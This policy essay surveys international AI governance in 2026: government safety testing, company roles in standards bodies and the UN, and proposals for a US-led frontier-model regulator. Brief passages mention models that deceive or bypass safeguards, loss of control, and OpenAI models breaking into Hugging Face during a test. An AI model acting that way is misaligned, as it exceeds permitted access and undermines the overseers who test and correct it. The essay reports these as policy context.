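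These studies are still the clearest example of test results being shared across borders. Two governments examined the same model and published summaries of their findings. The summaries left out details that would help an attacker, and both appeared after the model's release, too late to inform a debate about whether to release it. UK AISI has since published a good deal about trends across models. That gives other governments an idea of how quickly abilities are growing, but it is less help to an official who must decide whether a particular model is safe enough for the tax office.

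#### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. UK AISI did not get to test it beforehand, although similar American organisations did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

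An explanation emerged on 24 September. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied but declined to comment, so it isn't certain that the company would otherwise have given Britain the model in time.

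The American position has some logic, because if a model can find flaws in government networks, each additional organisation that holds it is another place from which someone could steal it. But a delay for Britain would disadvantage the United States too, because British testers had worked with their American colleagues on earlier models, and a second team tends to find faults that the first one missed. The official's argument about nationality would also apply to every future model, however harmless.

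The US government reversed its position within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story and noted that neither the companies nor the president's representatives had responded to questions about it. Companies now have permission to share their models with Britain but no guaranteed right to, so the White House could presumably ask them to stop again.

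Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected the trouble to get worse. He called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious", since Washington increasingly treats its lead as a security asset. October's reversal counts against the strongest version of that forecast, but the British institute still depends on models owned by companies in another country for its most valuable work.

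A legal power to inspect models might not have helped, because a government can hardly use its market rules to inspect a model that the developer doesn't sell there. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, but the act covers models that a company places on the European market. Anthropic's launch announcement described Mythos 5.1 as available only to a set of American organisations.

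### The international network of institutes

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The US institute was its first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes the network's work fairly well. It leaves out the word "safety", which the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier.

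Most of that work concerns how to test. For the founding meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. The tests covered general knowledge, performance in several languages, and the tendency to invent facts when summarising a document. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results. If Japan reports that a model passed and Australia reports that it failed, a third country has to know whether the two tested it in the same way before it can use either report.

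A second exercise compared the strength of safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. It also used open-weight models, this time from Mistral and Google, and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. Developers could easily miss this gap because they do much of their safety work in English. For Kenya's government, it could be the most useful finding the network has published. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and hacking. Here too, the members were mainly trying to improve their methods.

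None of this gave Kenya or Singapore access to an unreleased American model, since each institute still has to arrange its own access. A small institute can learn from the network how to test a model for hacking ability, but it may have to wait until the model is released before testing it.

Pairs of members can go further than the whole network. Britain and Canada formed a partnership in October 2026. They can combine staff and compare findings, which should help Canada in particular because its institute is younger. But neither is the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. To test those companies' models, both institutes still need the companies' consent and, after September, the US government's.

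### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies considered the findings too dangerous to publish, but governments needed to know about them. Anthropic (2026) published the companies' joint statement on 5 December. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and updating one product would not remove them.

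The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that "American SI [super intelligence] companies have disclosed discoveries" about cryptography in current use. The announcement did not name the companies, which identified themselves three days later. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had been briefed by the Americans and had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

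| Who | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and the methods that revealed them | Their own tests |
| US government | The weaknesses | The two companies |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid | The US government |
| Everyone else, 2 December | American companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography | US agencies |
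| Everyone else, 5 December | Which companies had found them, and that the newer US standards were unaffected | The two companies |

Nobody has told the public which algorithms are weak. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards on their models, so that customers can't use the models to develop a similar attack.

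These precautions seem justified, because replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government archives takes years, and an attacker who knew where to look could start at once. Withholding the dates seems less justified. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without dates no outsider can tell whether that meant two days or two months. In the Australian Medicare case, the public could at least see roughly how long OpenAI had waited. Exact dates might help a rival laboratory work out which model made the discovery, but a rough interval between discovery and report would reveal less and would let people judge the companies' conduct.

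#### What the relay achieved

US agencies told people to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the older methods' weaknesses. A ministry in Lima or Jakarta can follow the advice without knowing which of the older methods has failed. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans, which suggests that they take the advice seriously.

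The ministry can't easily decide where to start, though. Suppose its tax records depend on one algorithm and its land registry on another, and it can afford to replace only one in 2027. The choice would be simple if it knew which algorithm was weak. The official in Jakarta has to guess, whereas an official in London may be able to find out if the American briefing included that detail.

Britain's involvement made the warning more believable. Outsiders could not examine the evidence, and both the companies and the administration stood to gain from a dramatic announcement about American AI. A second government with expert cryptographers had now vouched for the discovery, which was more convincing than another statement from the companies would have been, though the British agency had received its information from that same administration.

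The public messages were less successful. On the day of the joint announcement, the NSA issued its own notice describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The three-agency statement had reported no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They could both be true, for instance if only a well-funded attacker with a valuable target could use the weaknesses. But readers had no way to check, and by the weekend officials and companies were coordinating their statements to calm the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled the markets.

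### Secrecy as an advantage and a limit

Companies share sensitive information with a government largely because it can keep that information secret. It has staff with security clearances and buildings designed for classified work, and it can punish employees who leak and resist requests for documents. Protect Democracy's failure to obtain the framework frustrated the public, but it might have reassured a company that had just handed over a model without safeguards. Developers would probably provide less if journalists and competitors could obtain any test result on request.

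The information keeps the same protection when it crosses a border. Intelligence services generally share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without the supplier's permission. A British official who learned from Washington which algorithm was weak would need US permission to raise this at a meeting of the institutes' network, even if they were the best-informed person there.

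International organisations are poorly placed to join such a chain. The United Nations includes the governments that American agencies most want to keep out, and the OECD's reporting system is designed to publish what it receives. Either organisation could in theory set up a secure office with vetted staff, but it would still need the US government to supply the information. The US government can share that information with Britain without the extra risk of involving an international organisation.

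A single finding might therefore lose detail each time it is shared. CAISI discovers that an American model can break into a common type of hospital equipment, and exactly how it does so. It tells UK AISI which equipment is affected. The British government warns hospitals in general terms, and the network discusses how to test models on medical devices. A year later the company tells the OECD that government institutes take part in its testing. Each step is defensible, but a health ministry in Nairobi could read the OECD report and find no reason to check its equipment.

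Governments could share some facts about their tests more widely without much danger. A government could tell an international body that it had tested a model, on what dates, whether it had finished before release, and whether the company had fixed the serious faults. It would not have to describe the faults. The repository planned in the Paris Call could hold these records, and foreign officials could then compare them with what the company had told the OECD. The main obstacle would be that a government might have to admit it had not finished testing a model before the company released it.

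## Seats for companies in standards organisations and the United Nations

AI companies' engineers help write common standards, which could make the government institutes' test results easier to compare. Company staff can also take part in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the OECD and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The home government's role varies widely between organisations. For example, the US government casts the American vote at ITU, while a private organisation casts it at ISO.

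### National delegations at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, each have one member per country. A company cannot join either. Its employees can join a national committee, and the national standards body sends experts abroad and votes on the country's behalf.

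ISO and IEC have run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Roughly 40 countries have a vote in it. The American member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation that also provides the subcommittee's secretariat. A committee of companies, universities and public agencies works out the American position, and NIST, the federal standards agency, is one of its many members. China's member of ISO is a government agency, so the state can decide the national vote directly.

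The US government can still influence the work by supplying staff and money. When the Commerce Department renamed the office CAISI in June 2025, it said the office would help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 became a standard

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. It must adopt a policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data and suppliers, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

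The certificate covers a company's management, not its models. The standard requires a process for judging risk but does not define how much risk is too much, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model. SC 42 has also been working on ISO/IEC 42119, a series about testing that is more relevant to that problem.

A standard like 42001 goes through five stages before publication, usually over about three years.

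| Stage | What an American company's employee can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Draft the proposal and persuade the American committee to back it | Countries in SC 42: two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five must offer experts |
| Working draft | Write and edit clauses in a working group | The experts, by consensus |
| Committee draft | Draft the American comments and defend them at meetings | Countries in SC 42, by consensus where possible |
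| Draft standard | Argue at home over how the United States should vote | National bodies, in a 12-week ballot |
| Final draft | Argue at home again, though the technical content is now fixed | National bodies, in an eight-week ballot |

Each of the last two ballots passes if at least two-thirds of the subcommittee's participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. The United States and Luxembourg have one vote each.

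A company's employee has most influence over the working draft. Under ISO's rules, experts in a working group act in a personal capacity and do not represent the country that appointed them. For example, if a draft requires "independent" testing of a model, an engineer from a large developer might propose "testing by people independent of the development team", which would let the company use its own staff. If no other expert objects, the new wording goes into the text before any country has voted on it. Another country can challenge it later, but only if somebody there notices a few words in a long document and understands why they matter.

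### The International Telecommunication Union

Only states can be full members of ITU, but companies can join one of its three branches as "sector members", usually with their home government's approval. eTrade for all's *ITU’s Global Symposium for Regulators 2026 outlines guidelines* puts the membership at 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Membership of the standardisation branch has cost large companies about 32,000 Swiss francs a year.

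A sector member can submit proposals and send engineers to the expert groups that draft standards. An ordinary technical standard can pass without a vote if neither states nor companies raise a substantial objection during a four-week comment period. If a standard has implications for policy or regulation, only states can approve it.

Company employees can also work for their governments at ITU. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT) coordinates its members' positions, and its page *New Res (AI)* lists a draft resolution on standards for AI safety and trustworthiness. The lead contact for the draft represents China and has an email address at China Telecom, a state-owned company. The US State Department leads the American delegation to major ITU conferences and usually brings people from industry as advisers.

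A government can also try to end the work that its companies take part in. The United States and Canada proposed a resolution on AI in ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), and that year's conference adopted a version of it as Resolution 214. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) said the subject was of keen interest to American business. In 2026, before ITU's November conference in Doha, the US government proposed rewriting the resolution. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, the proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns, and barred ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

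The United States probably did not get all of this. Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that members agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI and to support international AI standards. These published priorities keep the term "artificial intelligence" but do not mention AI governance or ethics, so the United States may have got part of what it wanted. The final texts would settle the question, but CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that ITU has restricted access to them. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed.

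### The OECD's business committee

Companies have had a formal channel to the OECD since 1962 through a committee now called Business at OECD. Its members are national business federations, and the United States Council for International Business (USCIB) is the American one. An AI company that wants to change a draft OECD recommendation can comment through USCIB or send someone to the committee's meetings with officials. Trade unions have a similar committee. Governments make the decisions, normally by consensus, and neither committee has a vote.

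The main benefit for a company is seeing a text early, when officials can still change it easily. But a federation also represents banks, airlines and other businesses that buy AI, and they may want developers to disclose more than developers would like. The OECD also invites company specialists into its expert groups, including the one that prepared its 2019 principles on AI. A seat in an expert group is probably more useful to a frontier developer, because its employee can explain a technical point without first having to agree on it with the rest of American business.

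### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. CADE reports more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers.

Companies could take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance without joining a national delegation. The UN invited written submissions from companies, universities and civil society groups, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Companies could also apply to co-chair a thematic discussion, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported. The themes included the social and economic effects of AI, gaps between rich and poor countries, and safe and trustworthy systems. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside two hours on the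 first morning for governments, followed by one hour for all other participants, including companies.

The meeting's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary of it on 8 September. The summary does not bind any state or company. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement. One is that AI can help development if countries build the capacity to use it, not just get access to it. Another is that unequal computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that protecting children was another common concern.

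These points are easy to agree on. In the EJIL: Talk! article, three legal scholars compared the delegations' statements and found differences over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars also found little in the statements about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a danger to peace. They thought real commitments were most likely on access to the technology.

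The Dialogue gives a company a large audience but does not examine its safety practices. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs are supposed to seek common understandings on priorities for governing AI. Companies will then have a text to influence, but only states can agree to it.

### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created a scientific panel in the same resolution as the Dialogue. The United Nations says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* identifies the two American members as Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguistics professor.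 At least two members from other countries work for American companies: Joëlle Barral of France for Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia for Microsoft.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for Geneva. It covers seven areas, beginning with advances in the science. Its main warning, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), is that AI is advancing far faster than governments can regulate it. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, says the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI.

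A common baseline is useful to a country with no AI institute, which might otherwise rely on information from AI vendors. But the panel cannot require a developer to hand over test results. It depends on published research and whatever companies and governments choose to supply, so companies can influence its work by deciding what to release. Its next annual report will go to the New York session.

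### The American position on UN work

The US government used to lead UN work on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed by consensus. The August 2025 resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue also passed by consensus.

A month later, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, Michael Kratsios argued against central control of AI in his speech to the Security Council. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noticed the change of tone. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any future global agreement on handling AI disasters.

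Early in 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel. Kratsios explained the general position in New Delhi that February, saying that governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He added, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

That argument works well for some uses of AI, such as chatbots in schools, where Finland and Nigeria don't need the same rules. It works badly for an agent that breaks into another country's computers, or for a weakness in cryptography used worldwide. Kratsios's objection to bureaucracy also applies mainly to regulators, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue can regulate.

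In the latest vote, in late November, one of the General Assembly's main committees passed a Russian draft resolution that affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

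The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches, and this time many other governments objected too. The EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before its talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. The vote is therefore weak evidence of opposition to the Dialogue, which several of the critics support.

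The United States has also kept its place in the UN's technical work. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) reports that ITU's American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won re-election unopposed in Doha and that the United States secured a seat on ITU's 48-member Council. Alexander, a former US official, sees this as cooperation with Europe despite strained relations. Washington is also considering a permanent standards body that it would lead. It evidently objects to UN bodies that might govern AI, but it still competes for influence over technical standards.

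### Taking part without the home government

An American company can continue to participate in ISO and IEC much as before, because it does so through ANSI. Participating in ITU is riskier. If the American proposal on Resolution 214 had passed in full, an engineer could have spent a year on an AI ethics project that ITU then had to abandon.

American companies can attend the Global Dialogue without Washington's permission, but they have no state to act for them. Suppose Anthropic wants the New York session to recommend a common definition of an AI incident. Its staff can propose one in a written submission, but diplomats will negotiate the text. Because the US government is standing aside, Anthropic would have to persuade a country such as Canada or Estonia to take up the idea. A Chinese company can ask its own government, which wants the UN to have a larger role.

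Other governments may also trust an American company's promises less. If a developer tells the Dialogue that it will give foreign institutes early access to its models, officials will remember that the White House asked companies to withhold their models from Britain in September. The company also has to consider how the US government will react, since it can suspend the company's products. The company will probably keep to technical matters and avoid calling for new international powers.

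Two months after Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told it that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered weakness into a working attack, EconoTimes reported. Diplomats need this kind of information, and Microsoft can provide it without taking a position on global governance.

A multinational can also have its London engineers join the British committee that follows SC 42 and its Tokyo engineers join the Japanese one. The company may then have employees advising several national bodies, each with its own vote.

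### Who can afford a seat

Critics object that these forums favour companies that can pay people to attend full time. If a developer assigns an engineer who costs $300,000 a year to work on a single standard for half of each week over three years, it spends $450,000 before travel. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but it could exceed a consumer group's entire budget for AI. With experience, the engineer also learns which delegates to speak to and when a small amendment will pass without discussion.

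Microsoft's attempt to make its Office document format an ISO standard, in 2007 and 2008, is the best-known example of company pressure on national votes. A Microsoft employee offered partner firms in Sweden marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted in favour, which Microsoft later called a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled its vote, officially because one company had voted twice. The format failed its first ballot. Of the 32 participating countries that voted, 17 were in favour, and 26% of all votes were against. After revisions it passed, with 24 of 32 in favour. The rules prevented a company from forcing its text through at the first attempt, but a company with less money might not have tried again.

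Excluding companies would make the standards worse, since their engineers have seen how models fail and know which tests are practical. Most of the existing measures try to bring in other people:

- Many national committees allow each organisation only one vote, however many people it sends.
- ISO pairs experienced countries with newer ones and pays some travel costs for experts from developing countries.
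- ITU charges lower fees to small companies, universities and members from poorer countries.
- European Union law provides funding for groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work.
- The UN offered support to help people take part in the Geneva Dialogue.

Money is still a problem. EconoTimes reported that Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the New York session. Travel grants and lower fees don't cover the largest expense, which in the example above was the engineer's time. European funding comes closer to covering it, because it can pay for staff who follow the work between meetings. A government that wanted an independent voice on AI testing standards could do the same by paying a university to release a researcher for two days a week.

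## Proposals for a permanent standards body led by the United States

In June and July 2026, the heads of three leading AI laboratories each proposed a permanent body, led by the United States, to set standards for frontier models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind based his proposal on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic based his on the aviation regulator. Sam Altman of OpenAI cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), among others. Unlike an ISO committee, such a body could examine models as well as write standards.

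### Three designs

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposed a body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the June executive order. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

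Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. The laboratories would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories, though that would carry an antitrust risk. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority on the board, including winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing.

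About a month earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked for a law instead. The law would require qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wants legal limits on the power to block releases, so that an administration could not use it to reward its political allies.

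Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's full proposal, would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Amodei's essay has the outsiders test the model, whereas the summary has them review the developer's own tests and publish the review. A review costs less, but the reviewer could easily miss a danger that the company never tested for.

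The two ways of defining a frontier model have opposite weaknesses. A developer knows roughly how many calculations it will use before training starts, so it can tell early whether Anthropic's rules would apply, but an efficient model could be dangerous and still fall below the computation threshold. Hassabis's benchmarks measure ability more directly, but someone has to run them before a model can be classified, and a developer could tune a model to score just under the cutoff.

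Altman set out his plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his call for a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would agree standards, analyse the abilities and risks of models, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman had already made the comparison with the atomic agency in New Delhi in February, when he said that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*.

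| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Developers hire evaluators; government and industry make sure these have enough funding | No funding plan reported |
| Who runs it | A board with an independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members | A federal agency, possibly with authorised private evaluators | Governments, independent experts and others |
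| Subjects of the tests | Hacking, biology, deception, evasion of safeguards | Hacking, biology, loss of control, automated AI research | Abilities and risks in general |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release | Before release, with power to reverse a release later | No timetable reported |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody at first; later the body, for the US market | The federal government | Nobody directly, but the forum could deny access to those who break the rules |
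| How other countries join | They agree on international standards that start from the American ones | They join a coalition of democracies with coordinated rules | They join the forum and follow its rules |

OpenAI also published a governance proposal, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release and policymakers would have to build much of what the system needed.

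Hassabis and Amodei are closer than Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests. It contrasts Hassabis's voluntary start with Amodei's wish for a power to block releases from the first day, but Anthropic's summary allows policymakers to begin with a lighter approach, and Hassabis writes that compulsory testing could follow "quickly". They differ more over who would decide. Hassabis proposes a board of experts paid by the industry, and Amodei officials who answer to an elected government.

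All three designs focus on release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late. Amodei's plan addresses this problem best because it would require prompt incident reports and strong security throughout development.

### FINRA and its supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and gets most of its funding from their fees. Its power comes from federal law. A 1938 statute allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the law now requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to belong to such an association. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them.

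If a broker sells risky bonds to pensioners and hides the risk, FINRA can demand the broker's emails, hold a hearing, and impose a fine or a ban. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If the ban stands, no other member firm may employ the broker, so the broker usually has to leave the industry.

An AI developer that failed a voluntary test could leave the body and keep its customers. Hassabis's first stage therefore lacks the threat of lost business, which is the main reason brokers obey FINRA, and his second stage would probably need an act of Congress. In November 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not use government power unsupervised. A body that could keep a model off the market would presumably need a supervisor too, and the SEC may be a poor fit because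 its staff know far more about company accounts than about viruses.

The number of members also matters. No single broker pays much of FINRA's budget, but if six AI companies equally shared a hypothetical budget of $300 million, any one of them could threaten to withdraw $50 million a year.

### The aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a government agency funded mostly by taxes, many of them on tickets and fuel. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets published safety rules. It agrees with the FAA on how to demonstrate this, carries out the tests and calculations, and submits the results. The agency then certifies the design, the factory and each aircraft. The process often takes five to nine years, and the agency can ground the aircraft afterwards.

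Published rules would improve on the situation in June 2026, when the US government used export controls against Anthropic and the two sides had no agreed procedure for restoring access to the models. A company could at least learn beforehand what would get its model blocked, and appeal if officials went beyond the law.

The comparison is weaker for measurement. Airliner designers have to make catastrophic failures extremely improbable, which by convention means no more than about one in a billion flight hours. They can calculate this from the known failure rates of thousands of parts. Nobody can do the same for a language model, so testers have to rely on trials. If they try 3,000 times to get help with a biological weapon and the model always refuses, they can be 95% confident only that such attempts succeed less than about once in 1,000 tries, since the limit is roughly three divided by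 the number of trials. A million similar attempts by users could still produce up to about 1,000 successes, and possibly more if users are more inventive than the testers.

Government officials may also depend on the company they supervise. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional inquiry faulted the FAA for weak oversight and Boeing for withholding information about the aircraft's flight-control software. An AI agency would face the same difficulty, because most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them.

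### The atomic agency

The IAEA began work in 1957, and its member governments pay for it. Its inspectors get most of their authority from agreements with individual states, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to sign one. Each of these states declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and install cameras and seals. If their findings do not match the declaration, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot close a plant itself.

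Altman's offer of access resembles a bargain in the treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. But AI would be much harder to inspect. SiliconANGLE notes that developers train models inside data centres, where outsiders can see little. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched, so inspectors could not detect the theft by measuring what remains, as they can with uranium. They could count a company's chips, but the count would not show how the company was using them.

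The treaty also places the fewest demands on the most powerful countries. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept inspections only at sites they have volunteered. A similar forum would examine newcomers closely but largely exempt the United States and China from scrutiny. Altman also wants the United States to lead the forum, although he argues that no single country should dominate AI. The atomic agency, by contrast, could not have worked without Soviet agreement.

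### Making standards enforceable

The companies had already pitched a common standards body to the G7 at Evian. Two weeks later, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept the offer, provided that they and civil society help write the standards and that compliance is compulsory. Brookings also wants the standards to cover how companies treat competitors, such as whether smaller developers can get computing power. It warns that companies would prefer purely technical standards because these offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance".

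Brookings gives two examples from finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, but gets part of their history wrong. The G7 created the FATF in 1989 only to fight money laundering, and the FATF took on terrorist financing in 2001. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt collapsed. Brookings wrongly describes the committee as a G7 response to the 2008 financial crisis. The response to that crisis was Basel III, a stricter set of rules that the committee wrote and the larger G20 endorsed.

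The examples are still useful because neither body has legal power over banks. The FATF publishes 40 recommendations for governments, and officials from other countries examine how well each government follows them. The FATF then names the countries with serious gaps. For the worst of these, it asks its members to make their banks check transactions with those countries more closely, or restrict them. This makes trade slower and more expensive for those countries, which puts pressure on their governments to change their laws.

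An AI standards body could name countries that let developers release untested models, and its members could then restrict sales of chips or models to those countries. This approach might work against a small country trying to attract AI companies with weak rules, but the G7 seems very unlikely to use it against the United States.

The Basel Committee depends on national regulators. Its members agree on rules, such as how much shareholders' money a bank must have relative to its lending, and each regulator then writes them into its own country's law. Some regulators are slow to do this. The last part of Basel III was due to start in January 2023, but American regulators did not propose their version until that July. The rules can become binding, as Brookings says, but only because a regulator in each country has the power to impose them. The United States has no such regulator for frontier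 AI, so an enforceable international standard would first require Congress to act.

### Money, access and secrecy

FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members more seats on its board than industry members. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former chief AI officials at the NSA and NIST, doubt that this would be enough for AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that, before 2008, paid agencies to rate their bonds.

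The proposed remedy is to separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing software and equipment. Research institutions and civil society groups would do the evaluations, perhaps with RAND covering national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology covering civil rights. This would stop a company from paying for an easier definition of safety. But the evaluators would still need a great deal of computing power and access to the models, both of which companies can withdraw.

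Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend multi-year agreements in which companies promise both money and access, including access to models they use only internally. This is a valuable addition to Hassabis's plan, because one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that might never have reached a pre-release review.

Proponents also want the body to decide in advance who can see its findings. The public would get ratings, each laboratory would get confidential findings about its own models, and only people with security clearance would see the details of dangerous abilities. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has never needed such a system. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies.

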